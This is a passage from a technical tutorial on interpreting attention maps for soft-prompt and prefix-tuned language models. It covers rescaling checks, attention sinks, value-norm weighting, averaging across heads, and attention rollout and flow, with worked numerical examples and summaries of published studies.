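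Rescaling was the right choice because it removes the dimming that every prefix causes. However, the identity is least informative about the original model in the final layer, because the first 31 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers have already passed on altered vectors. A changed pattern in the final layer fits the two-layer derivation and doesn't conflict with the fixed ratios in the first layer.

The maps are also weak evidence about how large or how useful the change is. One example per dataset can't show what is typical. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether each heatmap shows one head or an average, and an average can shift even when each head's relative weighting of the input tokens stays the same. They also didn't compare against a random prefix, which might well disturb the final layer just as much. Only one row of a decoder's final-layer map affects the next token.

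They add a numerical comparison, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measures how similar two sets of vectors are, ignoring any rotation, any shift common to all the vectors and any uniform rescaling. A value of 1 means that the sets are the same in this sense. Wang and colleagues compared the outputs of layer 18 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a prefix, on questions from the TruthfulQA dataset:

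| | CKA similarity to the original model |
|---|---|
| Prefix of 16 positions | 0.88 |
| Prefix of 32 positions | 0.82 |
| Prefix of 64 positions | 0.80 |
| LoRA | 1.00 |

They present these figures as confirmation that longer prefixes change the attention pattern more. But CKA here compares the layer's representations, not its attention weights. They argue that prefix-tuning modifies only the attention part of each layer, so a change in the representations closely approximates a change in attention.

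That doesn't follow, because a prefix adds its own value vectors to a head's output whether or not the content pattern changes. In the four-task model, the outputs moved into separate clusters while the content ratios stayed fixed. The measure can also miss a change. In the two-layer example above, every position had the same prompt mass, so the prefix shrank all the first layer's outputs by the same factor and shifted them by the same vector. CKA ignores both operations and would give a similarity of exactly 1, even though the token the second layer attended to most changed.

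The two papers are therefore compatible on attention patterns. A prefix can change the content ratios in later layers, but not in the first layer it acts on. The papers disagree about why prefix-tuning does badly. Petrov and colleagues emphasise that a prefix can make only certain kinds of change, while Wang and colleagues blame the prefix and input competing for attention. A visibly different heatmap doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the prefix could have produced the pattern the task needed.

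### What a prefix can do in principle

Petrov and colleagues later became more cautious about the limits of prefixes, though the identity didn't change. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they wrote that soft prompts are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and "cannot learn novel tasks" that require new attention patterns. In the revised abstract of April 2024, they wrote that soft prompts are "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

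By then the same three researchers had found reasons for caution. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision, given the right prefix. Higher precision requires a longer prefix but not a larger model. For functions that map one sequence to another, the transformer's depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

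*Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) explains why this doesn't contradict the earlier result. The construction relies on how the input tokens attend to the prefix and never changes how they attend to one another. The proof restricts the inputs to the surface of a sphere, where the dot product of a query and a key acts as a measure of distance, so the head can work much like a lookup table. Each prefix position stores a sample point in its key and an answer in its value. An input attends most to the stored points nearest to it, and the head returns a blend of their answers.

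In a map of such a head, everything of interest would be in the prompt columns, so removing them and rescaling the rest would discard the part that shows how the model works.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to trained models. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, notes that the proof constructs suitable models by hand and includes no training or experiments. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) similarly objects that results in this line of work depend on particular weights, which training isn't guaranteed to find or even come close to. Petrov also lists residual connections, normalisation and the limits of numerical precision as omissions, and leaves open whether models trained on internet text have the property.

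One measurement from the 2023 paper suggests that trained prefixes may work quite differently from a lookup. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions, and examined how the last input token divided its prompt mass among the positions. In a lookup, this division would change with the input. In the first layer it hardly changed, so the prefix added nearly the same direction for every input. The division varied more in some other layers, especially the third, where the shares of three positions varied widely. This was a single prefix on a small model, but it is a reason to check whether the prompt columns change with the input before describing a soft prompt as something the model looks up.

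### A procedure for comparing the maps

For a fair comparison, both runs need the same text, including the same response, and each layer and head needs its own map. The steps are then:

1. In the prompted map, keep only the rows of ordinary tokens. Add up the soft-prompt columns in each row and save the result as the prompt mass.
2. Remove the soft-prompt columns and divide the remaining weights in each row by their sum. In the unprompted map, use the same rows and columns and rescale them in the same way.
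3. Compare the two maps in the lowest layer that has a soft prompt. They should agree up to rounding error.
4. Continue upwards layer by layer, and average over heads only after rescaling, if at all.

For prompt tuning, the layer in step 3 is the model's first. The same is usually true of prefix-tuning and deep prompt tuning, but some methods act only on the upper layers. With those methods, the maps in all the layers below the one in step 3 should also match, even without rescaling.

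A mismatch in step 3 points to a mistake or to a method that does more than add a soft prompt. The column labels may be shifted, the two runs may use different text or masks, or the method may also train some of the model's weights. In a causal model, the first content row can't show a mismatch because it has only one cell after the soft prompt's columns are removed, and rescaling always sets that cell to 1. Running the check in 32-bit precision keeps rounding error small enough to distinguish from a real difference.

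Shifted position numbers can also make the two maps differ. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so putting 20 soft-prompt vectors in front of a text moves every token 20 places along and changes its starting vector. For a fair comparison, the run without the prompt needs the same shifted position numbers. In LLaMA, which uses rotary encoding, position affects attention scores only through the distance between two tokens, so shifting the whole text does not itself change the scores between its tokens.

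Even with rotary encoding, the distance from the text to the soft prompt matters. Li and colleagues tested this by converting a soft prompt at the input of a small three-layer decoder into an equivalent prefix. The outputs agreed to about 15 decimal places when the position numbers matched, but differed by 1.3 when they didn't.

From the next layer upwards, one number per row is enough to locate the changes. This number is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rescaled rows, so it is 0 if the rows are identical and 1 if they have no attended token in common. In the two-layer example, the change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.27, 0.22 and 0.51 gives 0.31, so 31% of the content attention moved to a different token. Repeating this calculation with a few random soft prompts of similar prompt mass shows how much movement to expect from any disturbance. Only movement beyond that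 level suggests an effect specific to the training.

The saved prompt mass should be shown next to the rescaled map, because rescaling hides it. Two rows can look identical after step 2 even if the soft prompt received 5% of the attention in one and 95% in the other. In the second row, the pattern over the content tokens usually has little effect on the head's output.

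## Telling informative attention from idle attention

Language models routinely give most of their attention to positions that hold almost no information, so a prompt mass of 95% is not by itself strong evidence that a soft prompt matters. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, almost 80% of the attention went to the marker that opens the text. The marker is the same for every text, so it holds no information about the question.

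An attention sink is a position that receives a large attention weight but contributes little. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, point out that a large weight alone therefore doesn't identify one. Soft prompts usually sit at the start of the text, where sinks tend to form, so bright columns at prompt positions are ambiguous until someone checks what those positions contribute to the heads' output.

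### Why sinks form

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no position holds anything useful for that head. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. So by default, the head puts a large weight on a short vector and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

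Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax attention can solve one task of this kind only by attending to the opening marker when it should output zero. Each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the opening marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. As a one-layer model's error approaches zero, its attention weight on the opening marker approaches 1 at every non-trigger position. If ordinary tokens kept some of the weight there, the model could output zero only by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, which would remove them from the average at the trigger.

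For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, can solve the task without putting any weight on the marker.

Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads are useful because they limit how much information attention mixes between positions. Too much mixing over many layers makes the vectors at different positions alike. They changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. The change affected other positions much more when they removed the opening marker. This result fits the idea that a head attending to a sink mixes very little, though removing a marker that the model relies on may also disturb the model in other ways.

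*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks that write enormous numbers into a few entries of the first position's vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly finds that these numbers appear abruptly within one layer. Before each attention block, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks all but those few entries to almost nothing. The first position's key is then nearly the same whatever the token, so a head can learn queries that match it by default.

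In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed these enormous entries when placed first. They attribute this to the causal mask, which lets the first position attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same transformation to it in every text.

Sinks can form without the enormous entries, however. Sun and colleagues replaced the usual normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately, and trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are among the heads, rose from 46% to 61%. Gates that let each head scale down its own output removed the sinks with little effect on the model's quality. Softmax heads seem to need sinks mainly when they have no other way to output nothing.

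*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, though gating had no such effect in the paper's own models of about a million parameters. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. A sink may be a null position, or it may store information that the model retrieves later, and an attention map would show the same bright column in either case.

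### How a soft prompt can take over the role

In prompt tuning, the first learned vector usually occupies the first position and can attend only to itself, so it should often become the sink for the same reason a word in that position would. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, the few vocabulary items that failed to become sinks were mostly rare characters whose vectors had barely moved from their random initial values. A soft prompt that starts from random numbers may therefore behave differently from one that starts from the vectors of common words.

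Prefix-tuning differs because the prefix positions have no residual stream where enormous entries could build up. But training sets their keys directly, and can place them wherever a head's queries match them best. A prefix also gives the first token of the text something besides itself to attend to, so that token loses the isolation that, according to Sun and colleagues, turns it into a sink.

Some engineers deliberately train prefix positions to be sinks. Su and colleagues describe StreamingLLM, which adds a learned placeholder token during pretraining and so reduces attention to the other early tokens. CushionCache tunes a few prefix tokens to keep extreme activations out of the text tokens, which makes a model easier to compress. Vision models use similar "register" tokens to draw attention away from background patches. A soft prompt trained to classify film reviews could also become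 a sink as a by-product of training, and its columns in the attention map would then be bright for reasons unrelated to films.

### Identical maps, different outputs

The map can't show whether a prompt column is idle, because it omits the value vectors. Suppose a position in one head divides its attention between two tokens as 0.75 and 0.25, and their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A prefix position then takes 0.60 of the attention, and by the scaling identity the two tokens keep 0.30 and 0.10. The table compares three prefixes with the same key and different values:

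| | Weights on prefix, token 1, token 2 | Value of prefix | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | –, 0.75, 0.25 | – | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Prefix A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | (0, 0) | (0.30, 0.10) |
| Prefix B | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Prefix C | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | (−2, 1) | (−0.90, 0.70) |

All three prefixes produce the same attention map in this layer. Prefix A shrinks the head's output to 40% of its original size, prefix B leaves it unchanged, and prefix C reverses the sign of its first entry.

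The maps would usually differ in later layers, because the ordinary tokens would enter those layers with different vectors. But if two prefixes differ only in their last-layer values, they produce identical attention maps in every layer for any given text, even though the model's predictions can be completely different.

Prefix-tuning allows this because any learned key can go with any learned value. In prompt tuning, a single learned vector $p$ supplies both:

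$$k = W_K\,\hat p, \qquad v = W_V\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the vector after normalisation. Two soft-prompt vectors can have the same key and different values only if they differ in a direction that $W_K$ erases and $W_V$ keeps.

In a single head, two different soft-prompt vectors can have the same key but different values. If $p$ has 4,096 entries and a key has 128, at least 3,968 independent directions in $p$ have no effect on the key. But the same vector feeds every head in the layer. With 32 heads of that size, the keys together have 4,096 entries, so if the stacked key matrices have full rank, two vectors with identical keys in every head must be the same vector and have identical values too. In models that share keys between heads, the keys have fewer entries in total, so different vectors can still have identical keys. Even then, two different learned vectors will usually produce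 different states at the soft-prompt positions, so their keys will differ from the second layer on.

Deep prompt tuning has the same restriction within each layer, though not from one layer to the next.

### Weighting attention by the size of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the standard correction. A head's output is a sum with one term per position, so they measure the length of each term:

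$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

This is the attention weight times the length of the value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. The table applies the formula to the row labelled "film" from the earlier review example, with invented lengths:

| | P1 | P2 | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
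| Length of transformed value | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

On the attention map, P1 is three times as bright as P2. After the correction, P2 contributes almost seven times as much as P1.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so the correction changes little for many tokens. It changes a lot for the separator token that BERT places between passages, which receives very large weights. The heads that gave the separator the largest weights tended to give it the shortest vectors, so its actual contribution was small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This helps explain an earlier finding they cite, that changing the weights on the separator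 barely affected BERT's predictions.

They also tried a task with known answers. In a German-to-English translation model, they used attention to match each English word to its German source and compared the matches with human ones. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with the corrected measure. An established alignment program, GIZA++, had an error rate of 21.0%.

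That result depended on matching each German word to the English word the model was reading. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched each German word to the word the model was about to produce, the corrected measure still beat plain weights in the best layer, with an error rate of 41.4% against 47.7%. But the layer with the largest average contributions had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with an average of 62.9% over all layers. So a large contribution doesn't identify the layer that holds the wanted information.

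Soft prompts expose another weakness. The measure captures what a position adds to the output, but not what it displaces. The three prefixes from the previous example show this, taking $W_O$ to leave vectors unchanged:

| | Attention weight | Weight × length | Actual change in the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Prefix B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Prefix C | 0.60 | 1.34 | 1.71 |

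The correction ranks A and B in the wrong order. Prefix A adds nothing to the head's output, but it weakens that output by taking attention from the text. Prefix B adds a vector of length 0.47 that exactly replaces what the text tokens lost, so the output stays the same.

The better measure of a soft prompt's effect on one head is the length of $\lambda_i\, W_O\,(o_i^{\text{prompt}} - o_i^{\text{without}})$, which comes from the blend formula of He and colleagues. It can be computed from a single run with the soft prompt, because the rescaled content weights and the tokens' value vectors give $o_i^{\text{without}}$ for that layer's inputs.

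Adding up the vector lengths for individual soft-prompt positions can also exaggerate their joint effect. If two positions contribute (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), the lengths add up to 0.6 but the vectors cancel. Adding the vectors before measuring the length is safer, and Kobayashi and colleagues do the same when they combine heads.

### Sinks and soft prompts in three models

Aleksandrov and colleagues give the most direct evidence on how trained soft prompts interact with attention sinks. Their task was to label online comments with up to five categories, such as "threat" and "insult". They used Gemma 2 2B and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, while gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and uses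 4 of 32.

The two larger models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, were tested with trained soft prompts and prefixes of 100, 200 and 500 positions, and with an ordinary text instruction optimised by a method called GEPA. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a model that never assigned a label would get 0.33. Qwen3 scored 0.466 unadapted, 0.728 with the optimised instruction, and between 0.802 and 0.836 with soft prompts or prefixes. gpt-oss scored 0.631 unadapted, 0.755 with the instruction, and between 0.788 and 0.826 with soft prompts or prefixes.

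In a control on Gemma, Aleksandrov and colleagues added meaningless padding of matched length and compared how much it and the trained methods changed the model's internal vectors. In layer 6, the part of the change common to all inputs made up 96 to 98% of the change's squared size with the trained methods and 95% with padding. The padding lowered the task score, so a large shift in the vectors shows that the context changed, but not that the change was useful.

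They then tried to transfer the effects. Adding a prefix's average shift to the unadapted model recovered about 2% of the prefix's gain, and so did adding a random vector of the same length. Copying the vector for each example worked much better. In layer 20, it closed 92% of the gap in next-token predictions between the GEPA and prompt-tuned models, and 83% between the GEPA and prefix-tuned models. The useful part of the change therefore depended on the input.

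In Qwen3, the attention sink depends on one expert in each of layers 1 to 3, counting from 0. These experts produce the enormous entries that Sun and colleagues describe. When Aleksandrov and colleagues disabled them in the unadapted model, nearly all of the attention on the sink moved to the rest of the text.

Prompt tuning moved the enormous entries onto a soft-prompt position. With 500 learned vectors, attention also concentrated on about 20 of them. This concentration doesn't establish that those 20 hold the task and the other 480 are spare, since at least part of it comes with the relocated sink. Removing the 20 vectors, and separately the other 480, would be a fairer test. The measurement also averages attention from nearly every position in the sequence. Sequences average 653 positions, including the 500 learned vectors, so about three quarters of the positions whose attention is averaged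 belong to the soft prompt.

Comparing trained and untrained prefixes is especially useful. In Qwen3's chat format, the attention sink normally forms on the second token, which names the speaker's role. An untrained prefix of 500 positions was enough to move it to the third token. Someone who looked only at trained prefixes might have attributed the shift to training.

Two trained prefixes that differed only in learning rate both scored 0.807. The one trained at the lower rate kept one of the three sink-writing experts active, and its score fell to about 0.33 when Aleksandrov and colleagues disabled all three. The other had no sink on the text and scored 0.803 with the same experts disabled. The presence of a sink therefore didn't show how well a prefix worked. Two more prefixes trained at the higher rate, with different random seeds, kept all three experts active, so the learning rate alone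 didn't determine whether a sink was present.

Each attention head in gpt-oss has a learned sink for idle attention, a number that enters the softmax but has no value vector, so the weight it receives adds nothing to the head's output. The sink took between 13% and 70% of the attention in every layer. The first token still got an average of 12.5% in the full-attention layers from 7 to 17. When Aleksandrov and colleagues disabled the experts that write the enormous entries, the first token's share fell to 1.1%, and nearly half of the lost attention went to the learned sink.

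Prefixes on gpt-oss took over part of the learned sink's share of attention in the first layers. The attention weights that the model returns omit this sink, so rescaling each row to sum to 1 would inflate the prefix's share. For example, if the learned sink holds 0.5, the prefix 0.3 and the text 0.2, rescaling would raise the prefix's share to 0.6.

### Zeroing the values and masking the keys

Aleksandrov and colleagues also separated the effect of what a prefix adds from the effect of the attention it draws away from the text. They removed 500-position prefixes from the first six layers of Qwen3 in two ways, leaving them in the other 42. The first method sets the prefix's values to zero but keeps its keys in the softmax, so the prefix still receives attention weight but adds nothing to the attention output, as with prefix A. The second masks the keys, which returns that weight to the text.

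Without a prefix, the model had a task score of 0.453 and a perplexity of 6.97 on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| | Intact | Values zeroed | Keys masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, untrained prefix | 48.0 | 7.22 | 6.87 |
| Perplexity, lower learning rate | 34.0 | 7.48 | 7.16 |
| Perplexity, higher learning rate | 275 | 8.95 | 8.63 |
| Task score, lower learning rate | 0.807 | 0.412 | 0.509 |
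| Task score, higher learning rate | 0.807 | 0.759 | 0.766 |

The values in those six layers caused nearly all of the increase in perplexity on ordinary text. Zeroing them lowered perplexity with the untrained prefix from 48.0 to 7.22, even though the first layer's attention map stayed exactly the same. Masking the keys lowered perplexity by only another 0.32 to 0.35 for each prefix, which suggests that diverting attention from the text in these layers did little harm.

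The task scores are less clear. The prefix trained at the higher rate kept most of its gain without its first six layers. Zeroing the other prefix's values removed its gain, and masking its keys removed most of it, largely because 43% and 32% of the answers, respectively, became unreadable. For this prefix, the displaced attention may matter more to the task than to perplexity, but the unreadable answers make it hard to say by how much.

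### Controls for a bright prompt column

Length alone can make a soft prompt look important. If a position can attend to $p$ soft-prompt positions and $n$ text tokens, and gives each the same weight, the soft prompt receives $p/(p+n)$ of the attention. Rizwan and colleagues use the same kind of baseline for a single attention sink. With 160 positions, an even split gives the first one 0.6%, so a share of 50% is about eighty times the baseline.

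This puts the Gemma results of Aleksandrov and colleagues in a different light. In a separate timing run, their unadapted prompts averaged 158 tokens. Assuming a similar length, the even split gives the following comparison:

| | Prompt mass | Even split | Weight per soft-prompt position, relative to a text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors, layer 7 | 0.252 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Same soft prompt, last layer | 0.021 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
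| Prefix of 500 positions, start of its rise | 0.523 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Same prefix, at its highest | 0.940 | 0.76 | 5.0 |

The prefix's 0.523 is more than twice the soft prompt's peak of 0.252, but each prefix position gets about a third as much attention weight as a text token. Aleksandrov and colleagues warn that the two runs also differ in size and random seed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method.

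The baseline also changes from row to row in a causal model. With 20 soft-prompt vectors, the baseline is 0.95 for the first text token and 0.17 for the hundredth, so averaging over all rows exaggerates the prompt mass unless the baseline is averaged the same way.

An even split is only a rough standard, since sinks and distance make attention uneven in any trained model. A better comparison is an untrained soft prompt with the same length, position and kind of starting values as the trained one, run with several random seeds to show how much the result varies. If the untrained prompt gets a similar prompt mass, or if similar columns get high attention, training doesn't explain that part of the map. If the maps differ, training changed the attention, though not necessarily in a way that helps with the task. The perplexity of 48.0 above shows that an untrained prefix can seriously hurt the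 model's predictions, so the unprompted model's task score is still needed.

Comparing the old sink's share before and after adding the soft prompt shows where the soft prompt's attention came from. Suppose a head used to give the first token 0.70 and the rest of the text 0.30, and the soft prompt now takes 0.68. If the soft prompt only dilutes the row, shrinking every other weight by the same factor, the first token drops to 0.22 and the rest to 0.10. If it has replaced the sink, the first token may drop to 0.03 while the rest stays at 0.29, so the head attends to the text about as much as before. By the scaling identity, only dilution is possible in the first layer with a soft prompt, so a replaced sink can appear only in later layers. The Qwen3 example shows that the old sink isn't always the first token, so it's worth locating it in the unprompted map.

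Value lengths help show whether the new bright column is idle. The useful measurements for each head are the length of $W_O v_j$ at the soft-prompt positions, its length at the old sink and at typical text tokens, and the change in the head's output from the blend formula. If a soft prompt replaces a sink and its values are equally short, it probably changes little in that head. If its values are long, the head now adds something at every position that attends to the soft prompt. How much this matters depends partly on the length of the residual-stream vector it is added to. A change of length 0.5 is large if that vector has length 2, but negligible if it has length 200.

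## Averaging over heads, layers and examples

The checks so far apply to one head in one layer, for one text. Published figures usually average over many heads, layers and texts, because there are thousands of maps, too many to read one by one. Each kind of average loses different information, so readers need to know which ones a figure uses.

### Heads do different work

GPT-2 small, a common research model, has 144 attention heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose one head gives a soft prompt an attention weight of 0.90 and the other 143 each give it 0.02. The average is (0.90 + 143 × 0.02) / 144 ≈ 0.026. The average would be the same if every head gave the soft prompt a weight of 0.026, so it can't show whether one head attends almost entirely to the soft prompt or no head attends to it much.

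The difference matters because heads are not interchangeable. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured which skills got worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five of the 1,024 heads cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 percentage points, while average accuracy on four general tests fell by 1.0 point. In Qwen-2.5-7B, zeroing five of the 784 heads cut GSM8K accuracy by 60.5 points.

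Two of the Llama heads alone accounted for a 35-point drop. According to earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite, one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A head that put all its weight on the first number would add only 0.001 to that number's cell in a map averaged over the whole model.

These few heads are not enough for maths on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads but removed most of the others, the model did poorly. Skills also differ in how much they depend on a few heads. Zeroing five heads lowered the same Llama model's score on a code-writing test by only 11.7 points.

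Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a similar mixture in GPT-2 small when it copied from a repeated sequence of random tokens. This skill depends on induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Freezing the outputs of 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size. The five clearest induction heads accounted for 60.8%, and the other 25 made up most of the rest, although each mattered little individually. So a head that stands out in an attention map can be important without being the whole mechanism.

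Different heads can also contribute to the same general ability in different ways. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates, and found little overlap between the two groups.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of heads whose removal significantly improves a model's performance on a given task. If such a head attends strongly to the soft prompt, it raises the average attention to the prompt as much as a helpful head would.

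Similar averages are therefore weak evidence of similar computation. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, compared prompts whose worked examples contained numbers with prompts that used abstract symbols instead. They took near-identical average attention as a sign that the substitution makes little difference to the model. Their behavioural evidence is stronger, since PaLM-62B solved 27.4% of GSM8K problems with the numbers and 25.7% with the symbols. The averages add little, because they would also match if entirely different heads had attended to the numbers and the symbols.

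### A mean over layers describes no route

Layers run in sequence, and a mean over layers ignores their order. Take a soft-prompt position followed by "dull" and "film", and two attention patterns:

- Pattern X: "dull" gives the soft prompt 0.8 and itself 0.2, while "film" attends only to itself.
- Pattern Y: "film" gives "dull" 0.8 and itself 0.2, while "dull" attends only to itself.

Suppose the first layer uses X, where "dull" attends to the soft prompt, and the second uses Y, where "film" attends to "dull". Information from the soft prompt can then pass through "dull" to "film". If the order is reversed, "film" attends to "dull" before "dull" has received anything from the soft prompt, so none of that information can reach "film". Averaged over layers, the attention weights are the same in both cases, 0.4 from "dull" to the soft prompt and 0.4 from "film" to "dull".

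In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced a two-step route in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a text about a trip to Zambia. First, one head attended from the word "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote information about Zambia at the position of "a". Then a later head, which tends to attend between places that don't belong together, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to that "a", which was in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

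A mean over layers would show this route as two faint cells with no visible connection. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues against such averages in general, because they rely on the assumption that a position still represents its original word in the inner layers.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine layers that take their order into account. Attention rollout has three steps:

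1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix $W_\ell$ per layer.
2. Mix each matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's own vector forward: $A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices in order: $R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$.

Each row of $R$ adds up to 1 and divides a position's final state among the input positions. The table shows invented weights for two layers, in the order soft prompt, "dull", "film":

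| Reading position | Average weights | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, layer 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "dull", layer 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 |
| "film", layer 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 |
| "film", layer 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

The soft prompt's share of "film" after two layers is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.55 \times 0.10 = 0.225$$

The first term is the soft prompt's direct contribution to "film" in layer 2. The second, 0.12, is its contribution through "dull". The third is the contribution already present in "film" at the end of layer 1. The same calculation gives "dull" 0.42 and "film" itself 0.36. A plain mean over the two layers would give the soft prompt 0.15 and would not show that part of its contribution comes through "dull".

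Attention flow uses the same mixed weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the most that could flow between "film" and the soft prompt is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.45. The values for "dull" and "film" are 0.65 and 0.55. The three values don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. In deeper models, several routes can share a pipe, and finding the maximum takes a special algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

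Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention-based values:

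| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow did much better than raw attention in the last layer, but raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as either. The advantage of rollout and flow also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews. They compared attention in that model with gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token, and every correlation was between 0.08 and 0.14.

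### Where rollout goes wrong

Rollout averages over heads before multiplying across layers, so it assumes that every head can pass on whatever any earlier head wrote. But heads read from and write to particular directions of the residual stream. For pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang measured how closely the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads its values from. The match was significantly worse than chance in 65% of pairs and significantly better in 25%. These figures come from the model's weights, so they show which connections between heads are possible, not how much the model uses them on a given text. Still, they suggest that rollout counts many connections that can carry very little information.

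Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, so the value-norm correction from the previous section has no effect on it. If every head in a layer gives an attention sink a weight of 0.9, rollout assigns the sink 0.45 of the position's new state, even if the sink's value vector is zero. The calculation also omits the model's answer and the feed-forward blocks, which can amplify or erase what attention brings in. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates the same contributions whichever class an image model predicts.

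In a decoder, rollout is especially likely to exaggerate the role of a soft prompt. Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods on an encoder and warn that in decoders both methods are biased towards the first tokens, which is where soft prompts usually sit. Suppose each of the three positions in the example spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. Rollout then attributes 0.32 of "film" to the soft prompt after two layers and 0.94 after 12, although no layer preferred the soft prompt to the words. The soft prompt can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

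*AtMan* (2023) reports poor results from adapting rollout to decoders. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout's mean average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and observes the effect. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask.

Rollout needs another correction when deep prompt tuning is used with an encoder. The model discards the soft-prompt outputs after every layer, but an ordinary rollout still traces information through them. Setting each prompt row to 1 in its own column and 0 elsewhere removes these false routes.

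Researchers still use rollout, and some describe it carefully. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that its terms "information flow" and "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to how the model's hidden states change.

### Averaging over examples

An average over examples combines cells with the same row and column numbers. This works for words that a template puts in the same place every time, but elsewhere it mixes unrelated words.

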